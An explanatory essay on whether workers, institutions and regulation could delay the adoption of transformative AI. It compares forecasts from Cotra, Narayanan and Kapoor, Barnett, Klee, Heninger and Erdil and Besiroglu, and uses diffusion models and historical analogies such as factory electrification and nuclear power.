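# Human resistance and the adoption of transformative AI

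## What forecasts of transformative AI assume about adoption

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Most forecasts of its arrival estimate when developers will be able to build it, but people may not use it once it exists. Workers, firms, professions and governments have refused, delayed or restricted many inventions that were available to them. Resistance here means any such response, whether sensible or foolish. If resistance is weak, a forecast of when the technology will arrive also roughly predicts when its effects will follow, but strong resistance could delay those effects by decades.

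Definitions of transformative AI differ on whether the AI has to be used. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several early ones. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 of AI that "precipitates" a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote in 2018 of AI that "could lead to" radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. A system that nobody used might meet Dafoe's definition but would not meet Karnofsky's. Dafoe's weaker definition is more useful for studying resistance because it leaves open whether people will use a capable system.

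### The clause in Cotra's definition

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), one of the most influential forecasts, assumes adoption in its definition of transformative AI. The report, written at Open Philanthropy, uses the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI to estimate when it will become feasible. As quoted in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever doing so would be "economically profitable".

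In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra expressed the tenfold figure in terms of doublings. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and with transformative AI it would double every two and a half. Annual growth would rise from just under 3% to about 32%, slightly above the 30% that economists who study AI call explosive growth.

To date this transition, Cotra uses a proxy: the year in which it becomes affordable to train a single model that would bring the transition about if many copies were in use everywhere. The reasons Cotra gives for why the real date might be later are technical. Developers might lack the data or training environments even when they can pay for the computation.

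This division of labour is reasonable because it lets a forecaster study the technology without also having to predict what legislatures, trade unions and hospital boards will do. But a reader who takes the resulting date as the date on which growth will accelerate has overlooked the clause about profitable use.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy does something similar with the word "readily". Davidson says AI could readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their engineering and workflow, and if they were able to make them. The report measures the speed of takeoff mainly as the time from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily perform all of them. Other writers use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or for the period in which AI's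 effects on the world accelerate sharply. Ability could grow without such effects, since a company might take its systems far past human ability inside its own data centres while the economy outside hardly changed. A well-known test by the AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic effects, so AI influences the result only through its use. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within one year.

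### A model economy with one decision-maker

Growth models build their assumptions about adoption into the mathematics. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, simulates a loop in which investment in computing raises the share of tasks that AI can perform, which raises world output, which funds more investment. A single "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker common in economics, chooses how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. The planner also decides what fraction of tasks to automate and how to divide computing power and human workers among tasks, all to maximise the consumption of a representative household over time. The model includes no owners of threatened businesses, members of professions or voters who could resist these decisions. Epoch AI presents the result as a benchmark under "minimal market frictions and distortions".

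GATE does include frictions, some of them strong. Expanding the stock of machines and buildings quickly costs extra, and for a stock of a given size the extra cost rises with the square of the pace. Expanding computing hardware quickly has a similar extra cost, and the heat from large-scale computation sets a physical limit. Tasks complement one another, so the work that AI cannot yet do holds back output as a whole. The model has two extreme settings for displaced workers. By default, they all move at once to the remaining human tasks, which Epoch AI concedes may give a relatively aggressive estimate of AI's economic impact. In the other setting, none of them ever moves, which Epoch AI calls extremely conservative. The model also has two optional frictions, one that reduces the returns to research that investors can capture and another that makes the planner unsure how far automation will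 go.

These frictions all concern building, investing and moving labour, and none involves someone who could use AI choosing not to. Epoch AI acknowledges this and suggests that later versions could include rules that keep AI out of certain occupations, such as those of lawyers and judges. It also acknowledges that a model with a planner cannot represent how competing firms might withhold or rush a new capability. Another omission may instead make GATE's growth figures too low, because the model leaves out AI's contribution to research outside AI.

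### From invention to use

Three processes lead from research to economic growth. Invention produces a new capability, such as a language model that can read contracts. Application turns the capability into something people can use, such as a contract-review tool that keeps files confidential and works with a law firm's software. Diffusion is the spread of that tool through the firms that could use it. Each process can stall while the others go ahead. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built an early personal computer, the Alto, but the company never realised its commercial potential, and the technology reached a mass market through Apple's Macintosh. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from the sociologist Everett Rogers.

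*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. It found that most of these methods mainly forecast when a capability will first exist. Fewer forecast deployment, meaning the use of a system outside the group that built it, or effects on society. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

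How long the gap lasts is disputed. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads more easily, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both facts and decline to assume that the old lags will hold for AI. But the ChatGPT figure counts people who had opened an account, which takes a minute, while the electricity figure measures how long an industry took to become more productive.

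Diffusion usually traces an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then slow again. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, gave the curve its standard equation in 1969:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of potential users who have adopted. Each year, those who haven't yet adopted do so at two rates added together. The first, p, is the rate at which people adopt regardless of what others do. The second, qF, is the rate at which they adopt by imitating existing users, and it rises as F does. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, roughly the averages for past consumer products, only 3% of all potential users adopt per year in the opening months, because there is nobody to imitate. The pace reaches about 11% a year near the halfway point, then slows because few people are left to adopt. Half of all potential users have adopted after about 6.6 years.

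Resistance can enter through either number, and the results look quite different.

| | Share adopted after 5 years | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | 33% | 2.3 | 6.6 | 11.8 |
| Both halved | 12% | 4.5 | 13.1 | 23.5 |
| Only p cut, to 0.003 | 4% | 7.1 | 12.7 | 18.4 |

Halving both numbers makes everything take twice as long. Cutting only p to a tenth, as might happen if every hospital or court waited for another to go first, delays the halfway point by almost as much. Adoption then starts late but rises faster, taking about 11 years to climb from 10% to 90%, against 19 when both numbers are halved. After five years, adoption is 4% when only p is cut and 12% when both numbers are halved, so an observer would probably expect the second case to finish first, although the first does.

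The equation fits completed adoption curves better than it predicts adoption still under way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted it to early solar panel sales, and the forecasts for the following quarters missed by 47% on average, against 16% for a model of households weighing costs and benefits over time, because the early data did not yet show an S-curve. There is less evidence for AI, and *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) found only a limited number of formal or quantitative models of how it spreads. One study it cites, of a single American higher-education institution, estimated adoption at 2.34 times the classical pace. The worked figures above illustrate how the mechanism behaves and are not a forecast for AI.

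A legal ban works differently from either kind of delay. The equation describes how a technology spreads through its potential users, and a ban removes some of them. If the law closes 60% of the possible uses, half of the permitted users still adopt within 6.6 years, but adoption levels off at 40% of the original total, and greater enthusiasm can't raise it until the law changes. Barr's *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a consultant's attempt to score how much each industry could gain from AI, similarly separates the time and money that compliance takes from outright prohibitions, which it treats as a ceiling. The ceiling cuts the score of healthcare services by about a quarter and that of the life sciences by about a third. Those figures rest partly on Barr's own scoring, but separating the two effects is sound.

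### Four reasons for not adopting

The equation does not explain why people do not adopt a technology. Often it is not yet worth its price to a given user. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes a hypothetical human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. At that price, nearly every employer would be right to keep hiring people. Such refusals end when the price falls or the product improves.

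In other cases the technology produces gains, but they go to people other than those who resist it. A clerk whose job an AI system would eliminate gains nothing from the employer's savings, and neither does a profession that depends on fees the system would undercut. Their opposition may make society poorer and still serve their own interests. Improving the system does not reduce their opposition and, if anything, increases the threat to them.

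Other users would gain but fail to see it. When the engineer Tetsuya Mizoguchi proposed the laptop at Toshiba, senior managers objected strongly, but he persisted and the machine became a commercial success. Such misjudgement may come from poor information, fear, or status quo bias, which is a preference for the current state of affairs merely because it is current. Of the four reasons, only this one is plainly irrational, and even here the managers were irrational only if they had the evidence to know better.

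Finally, an institution may be unable to change even though the people in it want to. A hospital's doctors may all favour a diagnostic system that its record-keeping, insurance and staffing rules make unusable. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to redesign their work and retrain their staff, and they bear those costs before any gain appears. In Barr's model, the costs fall in the first 12 to 18 months and the value emerges over 24 to 42 months.

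It can be hard to tell from outside which reason applies. According to Langrené and colleagues, the keyboard August Dvorak designed in 1932 was more efficient than the QWERTY layout but never caught on. Typists may have kept QWERTY out of blind habit, but keeping it could also have been the sensible choice for each of them, even if all would have been better off had everyone switched. A typist who already knew QWERTY had to weigh weeks of relearning against the gain in speed, and would then still have found QWERTY machines in every office.

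The forecasts' assumption excludes fewer of these reasons than it first appears to. Cotra's clause counts only profitable uses, so it already allows for users who would not yet profit from AI. But it leaves out people who would lose from a use that profits someone else, people who misjudge the technology, and institutions that cannot reorganise. Davidson's "readily" also takes the capacity to reorganise for granted. GATE's planner considers only the consumption of one representative household, so people who would lose from adoption cannot block it.

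### Three views of what follows

People who have considered this omission disagree about how much it matters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the transformation to take decades because of human and institutional limits. Others expect the gains from AI to be so large, and competition between firms and states so intense, that those who resist will give way or fall behind. A third view is that the decisive steps can happen inside AI companies and governments, where the public's reluctance has little effect.

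Much of the disagreement depends on evidence about four questions. Do people refuse AI mostly because of errors that experience corrects, or to protect real interests? How often has opposition permanently stopped a useful technology, and how often has it faded? How far can output grow while some tasks stay reserved for humans? And how much can a developer accomplish with systems it never releases?

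## The view that resistance will delay transformative AI by decades

People who expect resistance to delay transformative AI by decades usually make one of two arguments. Some say that firms, professions and public bodies will need that long to reorganize their work around AI, even if nobody campaigns against it. Others expect a frightened public to demand rules that stall the technology. Slow reorganization mainly delays the use of AI, whereas strict enough rules could also stop companies from developing it.

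### Four stages between a method and its effects

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect its abilities to keep growing. They present this timeline as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and exclude military AI from their analysis.

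Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. The first is invention, such as training a language model on vast amounts of text, and the second is application. The last two are stages of diffusion, in which individuals and firms learn to use the new products, and organisations, laws and customs later change to suit them. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the four stages with language models, AI code editors, individuals who make simple apps with AI, and "extreme personalization".

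Products lag behind methods because developers' tests of progress leave out much of what a job involves. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, a strength of language models, while preparing a court filing takes judgement about strategy, which can't be marked against a set of correct answers. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers have to discover it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm. Privacy rules may prevent them from getting the data they need.

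Users then have to change their habits, which happens slowly but fairly predictably. Institutional change is less predictable because many parties have to act together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

Faster invention shortens only the first of these stages. If invention took five years of a thirty-year path, instant invention would still leave twenty-five. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think their forecast holds however fast AI research becomes. The obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design does not remove them.

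### Caution where errors are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used simple statistical formulas that are decades old, and none used modern methods.

They think safety is a major reason. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the American hospital software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made.

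Learning is also slower when errors do serious damage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this process took more than two decades, because safety concerns limited how much companies could expand the driving in each round.

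Doctors have also been selective about how they use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which a majority of American doctors said they used it, but that included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

These cases show that caution slows AI down, but in several of them the cautious people were right. Hospitals would have served their patients better by refusing Epic's tool. Such refusals end when the product improves, so they support a forecast of decades only if AI stays unreliable for that long or the restrictions outlast the reasons for them. There is some evidence that restrictions do outlast their reasons. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticize resistance to self-driving cars "despite their being safer than humans", and bans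 on legal advice from AI.

### What the 40% figure measures

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence outside safety-critical work is an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI. Most of those people used it rarely, although headlines presented the figure as a sign of very rapid adoption. The survey's researchers estimated that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of hours implies that people produced about a quarter more per hour with AI than without it.

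The survey also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached only 20% of adults in its first three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each technology, and that a PC was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. They say generative AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

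The point about hours is strong, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user but adds nothing to economic output. The point about price helps their case less. If AI spreads faster than earlier technologies because it is cheaper, its low price will keep speeding adoption. The upper estimate, a gain of 0.875 of a percentage point, would also be remarkable for products on the market for less than two years, since American labour productivity normally grows by roughly 1.5 to 2% a year.

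In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Having access to a better tool did not mean people used it. But use of the thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI's GPT-5 began switching between quick and slow models automatically. This counts against a forecast of decades of delay, because a change to the product quickly overcame a habit that had lasted almost a year.

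### The precedent of the electric factory

The argument's historical model is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

In a steam-powered factory, the engine drove the machines through a central shaft, so they had to stand in lines along it. An owner who replaced the engine with one big electric motor kept the same layout and gained little. According to Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow*, each machine needed its own motor, which meant redesigning the equipment. Only then could owners arrange machines in the order in which materials moved through the building. The new factories also gave workers more autonomy, so owners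 had to hire and train differently, and they learned how by experiment.

Factory owners who waited had a practical reason, because electricity saved them little until someone worked out how to build a factory around it. If AI follows this pattern, adoption could be delayed for a long time even without fear or prejudice.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with large differences between technologies and between countries. They also found that newer technologies had spread faster than older ones.

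The average lag of 45 years would be a poor forecast for AI because it includes poor countries that received steamships or telephones long after rich ones, while AI's effect on world output will depend heavily on a few large economies. Lags have also been getting shorter, which suggests that AI will spread faster. But Comin and Hobijn's lag ends when a country adopts a technology. It does not include the years that firms then spend reorganising around it, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the delay.

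Software can also spread slowly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that every computer science graduate student had heard of the free operating system Linux within five years of its start in 1991, yet Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. But Microsoft sold a competing system, so the delay may have had more to do with vested interests than with how long it takes to learn new software.

A larger weakness of the comparison with electricity is that a sufficiently capable AI might be able to redesign a factory around itself, which a motor could not do. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire technical staff, security experts and specialist programmers. An AI that could do those jobs could start integrating itself with a company's systems the day after the contract was signed, and could also plan the employees'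 training. That would shorten delays caused by missing skills, but it would do much less to shorten those caused by licensing laws or by managers whose departments the AI would replace.

### Whether slow use also slows research

Most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe affect only deployment. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a system does not prevent a laboratory from training a better one. But two of their claims also apply to development. The first is that developers need experience from real use to make AI reliable at practical work. The second is that some new knowledge, such as the effects of a drug or an economic policy, requires experiments on people, and that societies will not and should not let AI developers expand these experiments quickly.

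Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, takes its argument to mean that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous one is widely deployed. If so, slow adoption would also slow improvements in capability, and the decades of delay would add up.

Events since April 2025 have not supported that strong version. Kapoor and colleagues write that AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose success is easy to verify. In programming, for example, a developer can run an AI's code against automatic tests thousands of times a day without any customers, so AI can improve at programming before anyone adopts it.

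Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones. They asked AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They wisely plan to repeat the test regularly with improved models, since AI has been improving fast enough to make such a result out of date within months. The claim that progress depends on deployment remains plausible for work whose quality can be seen only in use, such as running a school or treating chronic illness.

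### How Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their view

Narayanan and Kapoor have since kept their conclusion but qualified its premises. In 2025 they argued that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, would not lead to superintelligence because the external obstacles would remain. But they accepted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI developers achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) made this qualification part of the main claim, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still denied that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

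By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and had founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, partly to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expected the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly society would transform.

The qualification is important, although it appears in a footnote. If every major obstacle lay outside AI systems, self-improving AI would make little difference to the forecast. By granting that it might make a larger one, Narayanan and Kapoor allow that a capable enough AI could help remove obstacles such as missing skills, poor products and slow reorganisation. The forecast of decades therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from those obstacles and how much comes from law, politics and people's unwillingness, which intelligence alone may not overcome.

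They also warn readers not to treat a breakthrough in AI as evidence against their theory, since they predicted slow effects from fast progress. That is fair, but it means only data on use and output can test the theory. A sharp rise in productivity soon after an advance in capability would count against it. *ai is not normal technology*, though critical of their view, calls them "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

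### Barnett's forecast of regulation

Of the obstacles to adoption, law seems the hardest for better AI to remove. A post on Astral Codex Ten predicts that AI will manage much of its own adoption, but calls regulation a very strong argument for a longer gap. Regulation accounts for almost all the probability the post gives to a gap of more than ten years, although the post also notes that rules have delayed the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five.

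Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued in 2021 that regulation was one of three reasons to expect a long wait for transformative AI. He said regulation would slow AI as it had slowed nuclear power. His other reasons were that most technologies take decades to go from a first working version to wide effect, and that people were overestimating how general AI systems were. Given all three, he found it hard to see transformative AI arriving within 50 years.

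Barnett expanded the argument about regulation in 2022. He argued that to transform the economy, AI would have to take over much of management and make large numbers of decisions without human approval. He doubted that officials, voters and ethics committees would stand by. He also thought governments could stop it, because advanced chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars, which governments can easily find and control. In 2020, governments had put more than half of the world's population under some form of stay-at-home order, and limiting the manufacture of one product would be much less unusual.

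One weakness of the pandemic comparison is that those restrictions soon lapsed almost everywhere. Barnett accepted this but guessed that rules on manufacturing last longer. Critics also argued that politicians react to the algorithms their voters encounter and rarely to those that engineers are still testing. If they are right, regulation will by default delay the use of AI and leave its development largely unaffected.

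In *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022, Barnett revised the forecast. He now expected regulation to delay transformative AI by 3 to 10 years, down from 20, and gave 2047 as the median date for its arrival, with the mid-2030s as the single most likely time. Assuming no coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes or basic error in his thinking, he would have bet weakly on a date before 2039. Most of his reasons were technical. Language models such as ChatGPT reasoned better than he had believed possible, and he had underestimated how much companies would spend on training.

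Barnett dates the arrival of transformative AI by its effects, to the first year that world output grows by more than 30% or to an event of similar importance. His forecast therefore includes delays in deployment, and he notes that AI could become highly capable and dangerous well before that date.

The growth rate of computing power offers a way to estimate how far regulation could slow AI development. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post observed that effective computing power for AI, which combines better hardware with more efficient algorithms, was doubling more than once a year. A worldwide tax that doubled the price of AI chips would therefore set developers back by only some months. Another participant thought there was at least a 10% chance of far harsher controls, which would cut the computing power of the largest developers by more than 99%. Recovering from a 99%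 cut would take about 6.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, the cut would delay development by about six and a half years, if growth then resumed at its old pace. To delay development by decades, governments would have to stop computing power from growing for a sustained period.

### Klee's chain from a mishap to a standstill

Trevor Klee, who works in pharmaceuticals, argued that public anger could produce rules of that severity. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, had forecast a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would arrive by 2043. Klee objected that the fund had justified this figure with technical considerations alone, and proposed 2% instead.

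Before AGI exists, on this view, companies will sell less general systems that take over people's jobs. One of these systems will cause a widely publicised mishap. People who had never thought about AI will become alarmed and protest, politicians will respond with rules, and the cost of complying will nearly halt progress for a few decades. Klee's model is the American nuclear industry, where no new reactors were authorised between the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and 2012.

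Klee imagines several such mishaps. In one, a school's automatic security system fails to lift a lockdown during a shooting, and parents win a rule that humans must be able to override any AI. In another, a drug cartel uses AI to design new forms of methamphetamine, and the American drug enforcement agency takes control of AI models, adding months of paperwork to routine research. A military accident could have a similar effect by leading governments to restrict AI as a weapons technology.

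A compulsory override would change how companies deploy AI, but they could keep training more capable systems. The drug agency's paperwork would slow research itself. Klee concedes that none of the civilian scenarios would end AI development on its own.

Klee gives two reasons to doubt the common assumption that Western restrictions would hand China the lead. Western alarm might spread to the Chinese public, whose protests have occasionally stopped nuclear projects. More probably, Chinese officials would hear Western officials worrying that AI could rival governments, and would act to protect their own power. Klee cites China's crackdown on its technology companies and its severe pandemic lockdowns as evidence that it will sacrifice growth for control.

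Those examples show that China's government will restrain private companies and citizens, but not that it would give up a technology that might strengthen the state. A government afraid of AI outside its control could ban public use and continue development in its own laboratories, which would give Western governments a strong reason to do the same.

To cut the chance of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 2%, the backlash must prevent AGI in nine out of ten of the cases in which it would otherwise arrive by then. This might take five steps: a mishap, mass protest, strict rules, rules that stop development as well as use, and similar action in China. Each step would then need a probability of about 98%, given the ones before it. If each had a probability of 80%, all five would happen about a third of the time, and the chance of AGI would fall only to about 13%. Klee could reply that AI will have many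 mishaps and that any of them might start the process. But repeated mishaps would do less to make rival governments act together than to make alarm more likely. Klee also did not derive the 2%, but offered it "for the sake of this contest", in which the top prize required a figure below 3%, and admitted to not understanding how anyone assigns exact probabilities to such an event.

Still, a delay that lowered the chance of AGI from 20% to 13% would belong in any forecast, and Klee was right that the fund had left it out. The early part of the chain has also begun to look realistic. In July 2026 Narayanan described a political backlash against AI as already happening, and expected it to grow stronger if researchers handed their own work to AI without setting limits. The backlash had not stopped development, and in November Kapoor and colleagues still expected rapid progress.

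### Heninger's case for muddling along

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, argued in 2023 that ordinary institutions would be enough to halt AI, without a world police state. If a halt did require a police state, few governments would attempt it and fewer would succeed. Heninger was answering people who expected a world without advanced AI to end in tyranny or collapse. He thought it more likely that regulation would stifle one industry while everything else continued much as before.

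The mechanism is a regulatory ratchet, in which rules are easier to add than to remove. Each new requirement raises costs a little until investment is no longer profitable, so the technology can stall without a legislature banning it. American nuclear construction stalled for decades after 1978 because the regulator tightened its requirements, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger observes that someone who learned in 1978 that the stall was coming might have predicted war or economic collapse as the cause.

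Heninger also explains why research might not simply move abroad. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which depend on skilled people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit. When regulation destroys one of these centres, another country rarely manages to rebuild it. Countries are much better at copying a finished technology than at inventing one, so it is easier to prevent a technology's invention than its spread. Advanced AI is also vulnerable because only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of its supply chain. If money and talent then left for other industries, algorithms would also improve more slowly.

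This mechanism would slow development directly, unlike most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Heninger's other examples include research on geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate), which opposition from scientists and activists has largely prevented, and the genetic modification of humans, where China arrested the only researcher who had done it. But several of these examples involve projects with few paying customers, so they do not test whether a ratchet can hold back a very profitable product. Heninger acknowledges that AI might bring its users enormous economic gains, but argues that policymakers do not know this and have only heard it from people with something to sell, as they have with many earlier technologies. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because officials can watch AI systems do valuable work.

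He also claims only that a long halt is plausible, which is more modest than forecasting one. He says that effective bans result from a concerted effort and do not happen by default. Most of his historical examples lasted about 50 years, which he considers useful evidence about a 100-year pause but very little evidence about a 1,000-year one. Barnett similarly thought that a ratchet within existing institutions might hold AI research back for 50 years, and that only a much longer pause would require something more drastic.

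## The view that large gains and competition will overcome resistance

Heninger expected officials to hold AI back partly because they had heard about its gains only from people with something to sell. Other forecasters think the gains will become too large to doubt. A country that refused AI would give up several times its present income while its rivals grew richer, and its firms, voters and generals would press the government to allow it. On this view, resistance may delay transformative AI for some years, but not for decades.

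### The cost of refusing

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make this argument most carefully in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. Their review, written at Epoch AI, examines nine reasons why AI able to do nearly all human work might still fail to produce explosive growth, including regulation. Governments could restrict the largest training runs or make them more expensive, as they have with nuclear power. They could also forbid courts and hospitals to use AI without human supervision, which would reserve some work for people however capable AI became. Courts could interpret intellectual property law so broadly that developers lost access to much of their training data and investors were discouraged.

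Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are more plausible than they were a decade earlier, because AI now depends on huge stocks of chips that inspectors could find. But they doubt that governments would keep the rules, since doing so could mean giving up very large economic gains. Growth is normally limited because an economy can use its output to build more machines but not to produce more workers. AI that substitutes for workers would remove that limit, and most standard growth models then allow for explosive growth. In one of their simple calculations, output rises a hundredfold even though people keep a tenth of all tasks.

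If AI raised output even tenfold, a country that refused it would forgo nine times its income every year. The gains would also make it easier to compensate the people who lose from AI. Wages make up roughly 60% of output in rich countries, so a government could pay every worker's full former wage with about 6% of the new output. But workers would have to trust the government to keep paying, and they would have little power to enforce the promise once employers no longer needed them.

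### Policing a technology that keeps getting cheaper

In *The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Clancy and Besiroglu discussed whether governments could enforce such rules. Besiroglu estimated that training costs were falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a government would have to watch hobbyists as well as a few large companies to prevent it. The human brain is evidence that costs could fall much further, because it needs only the energy and data that one person uses. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which is imperfect and has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading.

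This argument works better against limits on development than against limits on use. A hospital inspector does not need to monitor anyone's chips to find out whether an AI is treating patients. Using AI on a large scale also takes a lot of hardware, even when training is cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers, so nobody could secretly transform an economy with a small amount of hardware. Costs also fall partly because of research, which Heninger suggested strict rules might slow.

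History offers little guidance, because few technologies have been able to multiply output tenfold. The closest cases Erdil and Besiroglu find are the farming methods of the Neolithic period and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. England tried to keep those machines to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans as futile. England's failure is evidence that one country cannot contain a valuable technology for long. It doesn't show whether a country can refuse one, because the countries that received the machines wanted them.

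Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth once AI can do nearly all human work, and they define "unlikely" as a probability of 10% to 33%. They give four other obstacles the same rating, and they put the overall chance of explosive growth this century at about even if AI reaches that level. They also list as an open question how a technology's value affects the strength of the rules against it, though their argument depends on rules weakening as the value rises.

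Two years later, both men were more confident. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say that AI agents able to replace human workers will "inevitably be created". The three had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they had a commercial interest in the claim. Luke Drago, co-founder of another technology company, replied in *Technocalvinism* that societies can still choose which technologies to advance first, and he called total determinism an excuse for lacking courage. Even if someone is bound to build such agents, governments could still restrict the work they do.

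### Clancy's billion little bottlenecks

In the *Asterisk* debate, the economist Matt Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10% to 20%, while Besiroglu put it at 65%. Both assumed AI that can do most or all human tasks, and both defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI, each in some part of the economy, rather than any single law or interest group to stop it.

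Many of these bottlenecks are rules that already exist. American carmakers usually have to sell through dealers, builders need planning permission, drug companies have to run clinical trials, and lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists need licences. People may also insist on human decision-makers in politics and law, and audiences still pay for live concerts although they can listen to the best recordings at home. Erdil and Besiroglu consider customers' preference for humans "very unlikely" (1% to 10%) to block explosive growth, because they think customers would insist on a human for only about 5% to 10% of present tasks. Clancy argues that the obstacles add up. He expects governments to update their rules, but slowly, through democratic politics. In the meantime, whatever AI makes cheap would shrink as a share of the economy, and the sectors that interest groups protect best would grow.

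Clancy supports this with a simple model in which inventing new technologies requires many different tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people who did those tasks can move to the others, which then have about 1% more workers. If innovation also becomes 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays constant. Clancy thinks this resembles the 20th century, when American growth per person held steady at about 2% a year despite a great deal of automation. For growth to explode, automation would have to become much faster or reach every task, and rules that reserve tasks for humans make both less likely.

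Besiroglu answered that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and required expensive changes to everything around it, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. Investors would also target the bottlenecks, because removing them would be most profitable. He thought gains of this size would give people powerful reasons to repeal or evade the rules. He also raised the possibility that workers would lose political influence as human labour lost its value, that AI could help governments suppress protests, and that companies could build data centres far from cities, out of reach of saboteurs. The people who profited from AI might then do much to shape the rules.

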